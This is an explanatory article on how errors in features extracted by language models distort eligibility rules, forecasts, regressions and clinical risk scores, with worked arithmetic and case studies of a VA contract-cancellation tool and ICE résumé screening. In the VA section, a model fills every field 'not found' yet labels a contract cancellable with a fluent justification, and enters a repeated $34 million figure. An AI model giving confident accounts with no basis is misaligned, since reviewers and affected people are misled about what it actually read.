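# Error propagation when language models extract features for downstream decision models

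## How extraction error enters a downstream model

Feature extraction converts a document into variables that a calculation can use, such as an amount, a date, or a yes or no. Clerks, research assistants and hand-written rules did this work for decades, but many organisations now use large language models. The variables then feed a second step, which may be an eligibility rule, a risk score, a forecast or a statistical study. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) call the first step upstream and the second downstream. They observe that researchers almost always treat the two steps as separate and use the upstream output as ordinary data.

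The *extractor* is the language model together with its prompt and the rules around it. Each variable it produces is an *extracted feature*, and the *downstream model* is the formula or statistical model that takes these features as input. *Measurement error* is the difference between a feature's extracted value and its true value. A *plug-in estimate* is a result computed as if there were no measurement error.

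Suppose a city subsidises childcare for families with a monthly income under €2,000. A language model extracts the income from a parent's payslip, a rule compares it with €2,000, and an official signs the result. One parent's payslip shows €1,150 for two weeks, which is about €2,490 a month (26 payments a year, divided by 12). If the model overlooks the word "fortnightly" and enters €1,150 as the monthly income, the rule works as written but approves a family it should refuse. Nobody looking at the form would notice, because €1,150 is a plausible monthly income.

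Reading errors come in several kinds:

- Omission: the document contains the value, and the extractor leaves the field empty or answers "no".
- Invention: the extractor enters a value that appears nowhere in the document.
- Wrong unit or period: the digits are right, but two weeks' pay stands as a month's, or thousands as single euros.
- Wrong entity: the value belongs to someone else in the document, such as the other parent.
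- Forced default: the form allows no blanks, so the extractor enters zero, "no" or a typical value where the document has nothing.

### Three uses of the same feature

What a misread income does depends heavily on what the city does with it.

The subsidy rule is a fixed formula whose numbers are set in advance and don't change with data, so an error in the input passes directly to the output. If a formula charges parents 30 cents for every extra euro of income, a reading that is €100 too high costs that family €30. With a cut-off, the effect of errors depends on how many people are close to it. Haider and Stephens (2020), in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, compared what 8,031 single Americans told a survey about their 1972 earnings with the same people's tax records, using a hypothetical eligibility line of roughly $2,100. The tax records put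 39.1% of them at or below the line, and the survey put 40.4% there. These totals were close because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, but the survey put about 7% of individuals on the wrong side. The errors came from people's own answers, not from a language model, but the arithmetic is the same for a misread payslip. The error rates also depended on where the line was. At a higher cut-off, under which 87.2% of people qualified, the survey wrongly admitted 14.9% of those who should have failed and wrongly excluded only 1.6% of those who should have passed.

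The city might also train a *predictor* on the extracted features, for example to forecast how many hours of care each family will use next year. The predictor learns the relation between *extracted* income and hours, which is the relation the city needs if the same extractor reads next year's payslips. Noise makes the forecasts less accurate, but the trained predictor already accounts for it. The danger is that the kind of error may change between training and use, for example when staff typed in the training data by hand and a language model extracts the live data.

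A researcher who wants to know how much income affects the use of childcare might instead run a regression to estimate that effect. The coefficient is then the result, so a distorted coefficient is a wrong finding even if every forecast made from it is tolerable. Lecture notes by Gao (2026), *AI/ML Generated Regressors*, similarly distinguish prediction from estimation for language models, following work by Ludwig and co-authors. In prediction problems, the main worry is leakage, meaning that the test cases were in the language model's training data. In estimation problems, the worry is measurement error, and the remedy is a small set of hand-checked documents.

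A constant error affects the three uses differently. Suppose the extractor always takes gross pay instead of net and overstates every income by €200. The fixed rule now refuses every family with a true income between €1,800 and €2,000. The predictor loses no accuracy. The regression slope doesn't change either, because adding the same amount to every income shifts the line sideways without tilting it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) finds the same in a simulation, where the slope is 0.49, essentially the error-free value. But an error that scales every income does change the slope. If the extractor enters fortnightly pay as monthly for everybody, all incomes shrink to 46% of their true size and the estimated effect of one euro more than doubles.

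### Classical, differential and group-dependent error

Statisticians classify measurement errors by the variables they are related to. Here X is the true income, W is the extracted income, U = W − X is the error, and Y is the outcome (hours of care).

*Classical error* is random error with mean zero that is unrelated to the true value and to everything else in the model. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, gives the core conditions that the error is uncorrelated with the true variables and with the random disturbance in the regression. The error from reading a smudged digit on a payslip comes close to this if the extractor guesses too high as often as too low.

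Extraction error is *differential* if it depends on the outcome even among cases with the same true value. For example, error in extracted income is differential if, among families with the same true income, the extractor errs more, or in another direction, for those who use a lot of care. For a yes/no feature, error is non-differential if *sensitivity* (the share of actual yes cases that the extractor labels yes) and *specificity* (the share of actual no cases that it labels no) are the same whatever the outcome.

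An extractor with no access to the outcome can still make differential errors, meaning errors that depend on the outcome. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, include the opposite belief among five myths they correct for epidemiologists. For example, people with a strong family history of disease may recall it more accurately, and they also fall ill more often, so the error depends on the outcome even though the researchers collected the answers years earlier. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to identify which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model detected postings that mention remote work near the top of a short text and tended to miss those that mention it once in a long one. Long postings advertise better-paid jobs, and among otherwise similar remote postings, the missed ones paid about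 8% more than the detected ones.

*Group-dependent error* has a rate, direction or spread that differs between groups of people. Researchers have measured it in extraction from résumés and patient notes. It can be present even when the average error is zero. Suppose the extractor now reads the outcome, hours of care, from daycare invoices, and overstates it by half an hour in the north of the city and understates it by half an hour in the south. With equal numbers of families in each half, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between north and south is wrong by an hour. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through the same algebra for studies in which a language model replaces human participants, and shows that the slope shifts by the covariance between group and error, divided by the variance of the group indicator.

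Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, judge language models' errors "unlikely to be classical", and trace the biases to the network's design, its training data and the frequent use of yes/no or multiple-choice outputs. Errors in yes/no features cannot be classical. If the truth is 1, the error can only be 0 or −1; if the truth is 0, it can only be 0 or +1. The error is therefore negatively correlated with the truth, as *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) pointed out. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn of substantial bias in downstream results even when more than 90% of labels are right. Repeating the analysis with a different language model doesn't help much, because the biases of different models are often correlated, as Dell and Rambachan (2026) note in *Measurement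 with Validation Samples*.

Classical error is still the place to start. It gives a clean formula, against which the messier cases are easier to judge.

### The reliability ratio

Suppose hours of care depend on true income through

Y = βX + ε,

where ε stands for everything else that affects hours and has no relation to income. The researcher has only W = X + U, with classical error U. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives a slope equal to the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. Take the two parts in turn:

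Cov(W, Y) = Cov(X + U, βX + ε) = β Var(X)

Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U)

In the top line every term with U or ε drops out, because neither is related to anything else. The error therefore adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance underneath, and the slope becomes

β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)).

The *reliability ratio* is the share of the extracted feature's variance that comes from the true value. If true income has variance 1 (in suitable units) and the error has variance 0.25, the ratio is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and a true slope of 0.5 is estimated as 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

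The highest extracted incomes are high partly because the error happened to push them up. Those families' true incomes, and so their hours of care, are closer to average than the extracted incomes suggest, which flattens the fitted line. An analyst who knows the ratio, usually from a *validation sample* of documents with both an extracted and a trusted value, can divide the fitted slope by it to undo the shrinkage.

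Reading payslips from ten times as many families would only make the estimate settle more firmly on 0.4. Battaglia and co-authors show that when extraction error and sampling error are of comparable size, confidence intervals for models that use machine-generated features have about the right width but the wrong centre. They contrast this with the older econometric problem of the "generated regressor", a variable that a researcher estimates in one step and uses in the next. In the case Adrian Pagan analysed in 1984, the first step makes the final estimate less certain but doesn't shift it, so correcting the standard errors is enough. For AI-generated features, Battaglia and co-authors argue that the main problem is bias, so attention to standard errors is misplaced.

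The theory of *errors-in-variables regression* is much older than that. Hausman traces the problem to work by Adcock in 1878, and Charles Spearman derived the shrinkage formula for correlations in 1904. Hausman called the tendency of estimates to be smaller than expected the "Iron Law of Econometrics." The law has many exceptions. Van Smeden and colleagues list several, including differential error, which can bias an estimate in either direction. The standard texts are Wayne Fuller's *Measurement Error Models* (1987) and *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models* (2006) by Raymond Carroll and co-authors.

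The shrunken slope forecasts better than the true one when the incomes are noisy. With the numbers above, applying the slope of 0.4 to noisy incomes adds 0.05 to the average squared error that perfect readings would leave, while applying the true slope of 0.5 adds 0.0625. So a model trained on clean, hand-entered incomes and then given extracted ones forecasts worse than a model trained on the noisy data, even though the first model's coefficient is correct.

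Rare, large errors can do as much damage as constant small ones. If the extractor reads 95% of incomes perfectly and enters zero, a forced default, for a random 5%, the error isn't classical, because the mistakes are larger for higher incomes, but the same covariance calculation works. The slope keeps a fraction 1/(1 + q·m²/s²) of its true value, where q is the share of zeros, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of true income. With a mean of €2,400 and a standard deviation of €800, that is 1/1.45, or 69%. The choice of default matters a good deal. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon exposure that gave people with missing readings the average for their area. If those averages are exact and exposure varies equally within each area, this produces Berkson error, where the truth scatters around the recorded value, and the slope in a simple linear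 regression stays unbiased.

### Yes/no features

Many extracted features are answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the employer's letter mentions night shifts. A regression on a single yes/no feature compares the average outcome among documents marked "yes" with the average among those marked "no", so each extraction error puts a document in the wrong group.

Two quantities describe the mixing. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of "no" labels that are correct. Let μ₁ be the average hours of care for parents who really work nights and μ₀ the average for those who don't. If the errors are non-differential, the parents in the wrong group have typical hours for what they really are, and so:

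average among "yes" labels = PPV × μ₁ + (1 − PPV) × μ₀

average among "no" labels = (1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀

Subtract the lower line from the upper one, and what remains is

(PPV + NPV − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀).

The estimated difference is the true difference multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, a result that goes back to a 1973 paper by Aigner. Farahat writes the same factor as one minus the share of "yes" labels that are wrong minus the share of "no" labels that are wrong.

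For example, if 10% of 10,000 parents work nights, an extractor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 900 of the 1,000 night workers. Among the other 9,000 parents, it correctly clears 8,550 and wrongly marks 450 as night workers. Its accuracy is 94.5%, but only 900 of the 1,350 parents marked "yes" work nights, so the PPV is 66.7%. The NPV is 8,550 out of 8,650, or 98.8%. The factor is 0.667 + 0.988 − 1 = 0.655. If night workers really use 26 hours of care a week and the others 20, the regression estimates a gap of 3.9 hours instead of 6, about a third too small.

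The same extractor does more or less harm depending on how common the feature is.

| Parents who really work nights | Accuracy | PPV | NPV | Share of the effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 98.8% | 66% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 26.9% | 99.8% | 27% |

Accuracy rises from the top of the table to the bottom, but the estimate gets worse. When a feature is rare, even a small error rate among the many "no" cases produces enough false alarms to dilute the few real cases. In the 10% row, an extractor with the same 100 misses but no false alarms would preserve 99% of the effect, while one with the same 450 false alarms but no misses would preserve only 69%.

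That last comparison holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. When they are related, as in the LinkedIn postings, Farahat shows that the estimate contains extra terms. The term for misses is roughly the miss rate times the difference in outcome between the cases caught and the cases missed. If the extractor misses half of the remote jobs, about half of any pay difference between caught and missed jobs passes into the estimated pay gap. Misses then matter a great deal, and dividing by PPV + NPV − 1 no longer corrects the estimate. The accuracy of the two predictive values also depends on the *reference labels*, the trusted values used to check the extractor. Judged by the employers' own "remote" field, the LinkedIn labels had many false alarms in places where remote jobs were rare. Farahat read the postings and found that 86% of these supposed false alarms were remote jobs that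 the field had wrong.

When the extracted feature is the outcome instead of the input, random error in a continuous variable, such as hours of care, leaves the slope unbiased but less precise, another classical result that Hausman reviews. Error in a yes/no outcome does bias the estimate. If the city wants to know how income affects the chance of working nights, the difference it estimates is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85, however common night work is. The same labels therefore shrink an effect by 15% when they are the outcome and by 34% when they are the input. For logit and probit models, the usual regressions for yes/no outcomes, Hausman cites simulations in which as little as 2% misclassification caused significant bias even in large samples.

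### How one feature's error reaches another's coefficient

Most downstream models use several features at once, and an error in one can bias the coefficients on the others. Suppose the city's researcher includes both income and years of schooling, scaled so that their true values each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The extractor reads schooling perfectly but reads income with classical error of variance 0.25, so extracted income on its own has a reliability ratio of 0.8.

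In a regression on both income and schooling, the coefficient on income comes from comparing families with the same schooling. Schooling explains a quarter of the variance in true income (the square of their 0.5 correlation), which leaves 0.75. It explains none of the extraction error, so the full error variance of 0.25 remains. Among families with equal schooling, extracted income has a variance of 1.00, of which 0.75 comes from true income, so income keeps 75% of its effect. That is less than the 80% it would keep alone, even though schooling is measured accurately.

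Families with more schooling tend to have higher incomes, by half a unit for each unit of schooling. Because the noisy income column misses 25% of the income effect, the regression attributes part of that effect to schooling. This adds 0.5 × 25% = 12.5% of the income effect to the schooling coefficient.

This can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.5 for income and −0.05 for schooling, so more schooling slightly reduces the use of care. The regression estimates 0.375 for income and −0.05 + 0.0625 = +0.0125 for schooling. Schooling now appears to slightly increase the use of care, even though the extractor read every schooling entry correctly. With a large enough sample, the wrong sign would be statistically significant.

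Error in one feature biases the coefficient on a second feature if the two are correlated and the first has a real effect on the outcome, as *Standard Formulation*, a reference page on causal models, explains. The error, the correlation and the effect multiply, so the bias is zero if any of them is zero. With many features, the estimated coefficients are about (S + E)⁻¹Sβ, where S holds the variances and covariances of the true features, E holds those of the errors, and β holds the true coefficients. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out this classical case to contrast it with misclassified categories, to which it need not apply. When several features contain errors, the bias in any one coefficient can go in either direction, as *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes for studies of diet and disease.

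A fixed formula avoids this problem because nobody estimates its coefficients. In a trained predictor, shifting weight from noisy income to schooling improves the forecast, because schooling is measured cleanly and partly substitutes for income. The shift becomes a problem when someone reads the weights as reasons, for instance to explain to a parent why their family received a particular forecast.

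Signs can also flip with a single feature in the model, if the error is systematic enough. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), language models prepared data from a long-running survey, and the researchers reran simple regressions on the results. A recoding bug in one model's dataset changed the coefficient of economic activity on income at age 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The best model's dataset reproduced all six coefficients exactly. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reanalysed three studies with labels from different language models and found a sign flip in one. In another, the best-performing model stayed close to the hand-labelled benchmark while others overstated the effect. The authors call the influence of model choice on the coefficients unpredictable.

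## Contract cancellations and recruit training decided on misread documents

In 2025 two US government agencies used AI tools to sort large numbers of documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, was looking for recruits who needed less training. Each contract or recruit got a label, and a wrong label could change the outcome for that contract or person, as with the family near the subsidy cut-off. Reliability ratios matter little here because neither agency was estimating a coefficient.

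### The "munchable" contracts

An executive order of February 2025 gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 76,000 contracts. On his second day, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, used AI to help write a tool to review them. Lavingia had no background in health care or government, according to the news organisation ProPublica (2025), which obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. ProPublica showed both to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called the script flawed.

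The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. On the first pass, the model filled in ten fields, including the contract number, the vendor, the total value in dollars, and whether the document modified an earlier contract. On the second pass, it labelled the contract "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel, or "not munchable". Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes the prompt, which sorted contracts by their distance from patients. Direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, was Level 0, and consultants whose work VA employees couldn't take over were Level 1, both not munchable. Munchable contracts included anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", diversity programmes, and services that employees could easily provide themselves.

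Many of the bad labels came from the prompt's instructions and would have appeared even if the model had read every word correctly. The prompt had no information about how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires. The model flagged several internet service contracts as far removed from clinical care. Lavingia had listed compliance audits of medical billing among the exceptions to keep, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". It flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that employees could do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

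The model also made reading errors. Both passes cut each contract off after 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for. Experts pointed out that OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long.

Truncation causes omissions that even a better model could not prevent, because the missing text never reaches it. The omissions depend on the document's length and the position of the relevant sentence, so a 2,000-word contract loses nothing, while a 25,000-word contract loses nine-tenths of its text. The error rate therefore correlates with anything that correlates with length, such as the size or complexity of the service, much as mentions of remote work were missed in long job postings in Farahat's study. Truncation may also explain why the model flagged very few contracts under the diversity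 criterion, although the prompt called for cancelling them. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages would hardly ever contain the information, so the low count is weak evidence of how many such contracts the VA had.

The second pass couldn't recover information the first one missed, because both used the same opening pages. In one case the model wrote "not found" in every field and still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients".

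That label was in effect a forced default. The first pass could return "Not found" when information was missing, but the second pass had no equivalent. Its only third option, "N/A", was for contract modifications. The model therefore had to label a contract munchable or not munchable even when it had no information about it, and here the default assumption favoured cancellation.

### The $34 million contracts

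The model recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, about 1/970 of the recorded value.

ProPublica found two sources of wrong values. Sometimes the model received an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount in it, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Neither explains why so many contracts ended up with the same figure, $34 million. Lavingia's prompt didn't set that figure as a default, and it let the model write "Not found". One possible cause is a number printed on a standard form, such as a size limit for small businesses, which would appear in every contract that used the form. This is a guess, since ProPublica doesn't trace the figure to a particular passage.

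Whatever the cause, the entries look just like those from a forced default, which puts the same value into every record with a gap. If that value is higher than nearly all the true ones, nearly all the errors are overestimates.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel in a total. Suppose an extractor misreads 1,100 contracts by a typical $100,000 each, too high as often as too low. The errors mostly offset one another, and the total is off by about $3.3 million (the typical error times the square root of 1,100). If the extractor instead overstates every contract by $100,000, the total is off by $110 million. Reading more contracts makes the average more accurate in the first case but not in the second.

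A simple count exposes identical errors. A single $34 million contract looks unremarkable in a large hospital system, but a tally of how often each amount occurs would have put $34 million at or near the top, with about 1,100 entries. The tool didn't need to read the amounts, because public databases such as USASpending already hold them. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

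The misread value of $34 million appeared alongside the munchable label but was not used to decide it. For the second pass, the code put the first 10,000 characters of the contract into the prompt again and left out all ten extracted fields.

A wrong amount could still have affected the model's judgment of maintenance contracts, because the second prompt told it to consider whether the price seemed reasonable and to flag excessive costs. But the model would have had to misread the amount again in the same opening pages, since it did not receive the value extracted earlier. The extracted value itself could have mattered only to the people who received the list, if they took a contract's size into account. Lavingia acknowledged the errors in the amounts and said VA staff later corrected them.

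### Who checked the list, and what the VA cancelled

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the VA terminated no contract "without human review". He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times.

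Many of the VA employees who spoke anonymously to ProPublica said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. The short deadlines and the email predate Lavingia's tool, so they show how the VA handled earlier DOGE lists and not necessarily the tool's list. Checking 2,000 contracts properly, at half an hour each, would have taken 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks for one person working full time.

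The number of flagged contracts the VA cancelled is uncertain. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) reports that ProPublica's reporters looked up flagged contracts on public contracting websites, tried to speak to people who knew what the contracts did, and confirmed at least two dozen cancellations. One of the cancelled contracts maintained a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, another paid for the analysis of blood samples in a research project, and a third provided tools to measure and improve nursing care.

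The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. The share of flagged contracts it cancelled lies between about 1%, counting only confirmed cases, and a little under 30%, assuming every cancelled contract had been flagged. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many of them the VA would have cancelled without the tool. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. ProPublica reported that they wrote that the list of cancellations the VA had given them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

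### "Officer" in the résumés of ICE recruits

In autumn 2025 ICE was trying to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year. Recruits who had already worked in law enforcement could take a four-week online course. Everyone else had to spend eight weeks at a federal training centre in Georgia, on a course covering immigration law, firearms and physical fitness. ICE used an AI tool to identify the experienced recruits from their résumés.

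Two officials told NBC News in January 2026 that the tool put every applicant whose résumé contained the word "officer" in the four-week group, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. That included people who had been another kind of officer and people who had written that they hoped to become an ICE officer. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* gives "compliance officer" as an example. The officials said the tool had marked most new applicants as experienced, although many had never worked for a police force. ICE noticed the problem in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive, and began reviewing résumés by hand and sending misplaced recruits to Georgia.

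ICE has not disclosed what type of AI it used, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026) lists it only as unknown résumé-screening technology. A keyword search would make this mistake, and a language model could too if its instructions tied experience to the word "officer". The case is therefore poor evidence about how well language models read résumés, but the effect on training would be the same with either tool.

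The number of people affected is also unsettled. Officials who spoke anonymously to NBC News didn't know how many recruits had missed training, or how many of those had gone out to make arrests. They said that field offices train officers before they go onto the street, and that the affected recruits had probably received this training. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told The Daily Beast that the error affected 200 of 12,000 hires, that all 200 had reported for full training, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without it. ICE has since extended its training and scrapped a shortened onboarding process, according to CBS News' *ICE mandates additional training for new hires after backlash* (2026).

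### Why most of the people flagged can be wrong

A tool can recognise every experienced officer and still be wrong about most of the people it marks as experienced. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have worked in law enforcement. The tool flags all 100, but it also flags 270 (30%) of the other 900 because the word "officer" appears in their résumés. Only 100 of the 370 people flagged, or 27%, qualify for the short course.

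In general, let p be the share of applicants with real experience, s the tool's sensitivity, and f the share of inexperienced applicants whom it flags by mistake. The positive predictive value is then

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

With p = 0.1, s = 1 and f = 0.3, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.27) = 0.27. As with the night-shift labels, the result depends strongly on p. If half of the applicants are experienced, the same tool is correct for about 77% of the people it flags, and if 85% are experienced, it is correct for about 95%. If an agency tests a tool on a group with many former police officers and then opens recruitment to the general public, the error rate among flagged recruits can rise many times over without any change in the software.

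This makes the officials' remark that the tool flagged "most" applicants hard to interpret. If only 10% of applicants were experienced, flagging more than half of all applicants would mean wrongly flagging over 44% of the inexperienced ones, and fewer than one in five flagged applicants would qualify. If 85% were experienced, even a perfect tool would flag most applicants.

The department's figures suggest the second situation, at least among the people it hired. Its spokesperson expected more than 85% of new hires to be experienced officers. That would leave at most 1,800 of 12,000 hires without experience, so 200 misplaced recruits would be at least 11% of the inexperienced hires. On these numbers, about 98% of the flagged hires belonged in the short course.

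The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the officials were talking about applicants and the department about hires, and many applicants were not hired. If the spokesperson's statement that "two-thirds of the applicants were not hired" referred to the misclassified applicants, the tool had misread about 600 résumés. If it referred to all applicants, the number of misread résumés remains unknown. It is also unclear where the 85% came from. If the department used the tool's own labels to count experienced officers, the figure it cited to put the error in perspective would contain the same error.

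The arithmetic applies to any search for something uncommon, including contracts that an agency can safely cancel. The VA prompt listed clarifications from past errors, and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought the list probably dated from a session in which a colleague found an earlier version not aggressive enough. Such corrections raise s, the share of cancellable contracts that the tool finds, but they tend to raise f as well. If few contracts are cancellable, most of the newly flagged ones will be mistakes.

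### Reviewing the field without the document

Human review is the usual safeguard against errors like these, and both agencies relied on it at some point. How much it helps depends on what the reviewer can see.

Suppose a reviewer receives a spreadsheet in which each of the 370 flagged applicants has the entry "law enforcement experience: yes". The 100 correct entries are identical to the 270 wrong ones, so the reviewer can't tell them apart using that column, however careful they are. The reviewer can approve them all, which sends 270 untrained people to the short course, or reject them all, which sends 100 experienced officers to a course they don't need. Someone who knows that experienced applicants are rare might sensibly reject them all.

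A reviewer who has the résumés can do this easily, reading 370 documents instead of 1,000 and moving 270 people to the longer course after seeing phrases like "compliance officer" or "I hope to become an officer". The review still can't find experienced applicants whom the tool missed, such as a deputy sheriff whose résumé never uses the word "officer", because they aren't on the list. At ICE, such a miss would give the recruit some extra weeks of training, which is a much smaller problem than arming an untrained officer.

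The VA reviewers' task was harder, because the tool also wrote a justification for each label. The justification for the ceiling lifts is fluent and cites the right criteria, and a reviewer who read nothing else would think the contract was for administrative support. However, the "not found" entries in the same row showed that the model had no basis for its label. The $34 million entries had no such warning, because a wrong number looks like a right one. This is a good reason to let an extractor leave fields blank, even if the blanks make more work for the staff.

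An extractor can also quote the passage behind each value, so that the reviewer sees "compliance officer, 2015–2019" next to the "yes". Reviewers can then quickly spot false matches and irrelevant numbers. The quotes help much less when the document was cut off. If the decisive sentence is on page 30 of a contract and the model received only the first few pages, it can't quote that sentence, and the reviewer has to open the contract to find it.

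## Cardiovascular risk scores computed from extracted variables

Hospitals use fixed formulas much as the city uses its childcare rule. Staff look up a few facts about a patient, add up points and compare the total with a cut-off. A medical score has several inputs, though, so whether an error in one of them changes the treatment depends on the others.

CHA₂DS₂-VASc estimates the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, make strokes less likely and serious bleeding more likely, so doctors reserve them for patients whose stroke risk is high enough. The name is an acronym of the items, which have these points in the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*:

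| Letter | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C | Heart failure or a weak left ventricle | 1 |
| H | High blood pressure | 1 |
| A₂ | Age 75 or over | 2 |
| D | Diabetes | 1 |
| S₂ | Earlier stroke, brief stroke-like attack, or clot that blocked a vessel | 2 |
| V | Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 1 |
| A | Age 65–74 | 1 |
| Sc | Female sex | 1 |

The maximum score is 9, because nobody is in both age groups. To compute the score from a discharge letter, an extractor needs the patient's age, their sex, and whether they have each of five conditions.

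MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, now advises doctors to leave out the sex item, prescribe anticoagulants at 2 points or more, and discuss them with the patient at 1 point. A woman under 65 whose only condition is high blood pressure scores 2 points with the sex item and 1 without it. Patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or cardiac amyloidosis, two diseases of the heart muscle, should get anticoagulants whatever their score. An extractor could fill in all seven fields correctly and still miss these patients, because the form has no field for either disease.

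Even when every variable is extracted correctly, the score predicts stroke only roughly. Most items count one point although they don't raise the risk equally, according to *Role of New Potential Biomarkers in the Risk of Thromboembolism*, which gives a c-statistic of 0.6 to 0.7. This means that a patient who goes on to have a stroke has a higher score than one who doesn't roughly 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

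### How one wrong item changes the treatment

A 68-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure scores one point for age and one for blood pressure, so he should get an anticoagulant. If his letter lists a blood pressure drug but never uses the word "hypertension", the extractor may record no hypertension. His score then falls to 1, and the prescription becomes a matter for discussion. If he also had diabetes and an earlier stroke, the same omission would lower his score from 5 to 4 without changing the recommendation. Missing a two-point item can do more damage. A 60-year-old man whose only risk factor is an earlier stroke drops from 2 to 0 if the extractor misses it.

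Errors in single items add up quickly across a form. If an extractor reads each of the seven items correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.97⁷, or about 81%, so nearly one patient in five has at least one wrong item. Independence is close to the worst case. The share of fully correct forms would be 79% if no patient had more than one error, and 97% if all the errors fell on the same few patients, perhaps those with long and confusing letters.

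Most of these errors don't change the treatment. The table below is for a hypothetical extractor that always gets age and sex right and misreads each of the five conditions 3% of the time, whether or not the patient has it.

| Man with atrial fibrillation | True score | At least one condition misread | Wrong side of the 2-point line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68, none of the conditions | 1 | 14% | 14% |
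| 68, high blood pressure | 2 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 60, earlier stroke | 2 | 14% | 3.0% |
| 68, high blood pressure and diabetes | 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 78, any conditions or none | 2 or more | 14% | 0% |

The man in the first row reaches the 2-point threshold if the extractor invents any one of five conditions. The man in the second row falls below it only if the extractor misses his high blood pressure and invents no condition, because an invented condition would offset the missed one and keep him at 2 points. The 78-year-old stays at or above the threshold at any error rate because his age alone gives him 2 points.

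Extraction errors therefore don't affect the decision when a patient's score is far from the decision threshold or when the errors cancel out, but the remaining errors affect it in full. A predictor trained on extracted features could learn to give less weight to an item that is often extracted incorrectly, but a published point score can't because its weights are fixed.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the extractor still misses 3% of real conditions but reports only 0.5% of absent ones as present. The first man's risk of being misclassified drops from 14% to 2.5%, while the second man's rises slightly to 2.9%. A single accuracy figure per item does not show this difference.

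### The Berlin heart centre

In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on real documents from the Charité's heart centre in Berlin. The models received the discharge letter of each of 179 patients who had undergone a procedure for atrial fibrillation. For each of the other 76 patients, who had severe aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), the models received two discharge letters and three examination reports joined into one text. Besides CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the researchers computed HAS-BLED, a point score for the risk of bleeding, and EuroSCORE II, which predicts the chance of dying after heart surgery.

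To create the reference labels, two cardiologists independently read every document without seeing the treating physicians' scores, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also removed these scores from the texts that the models read.

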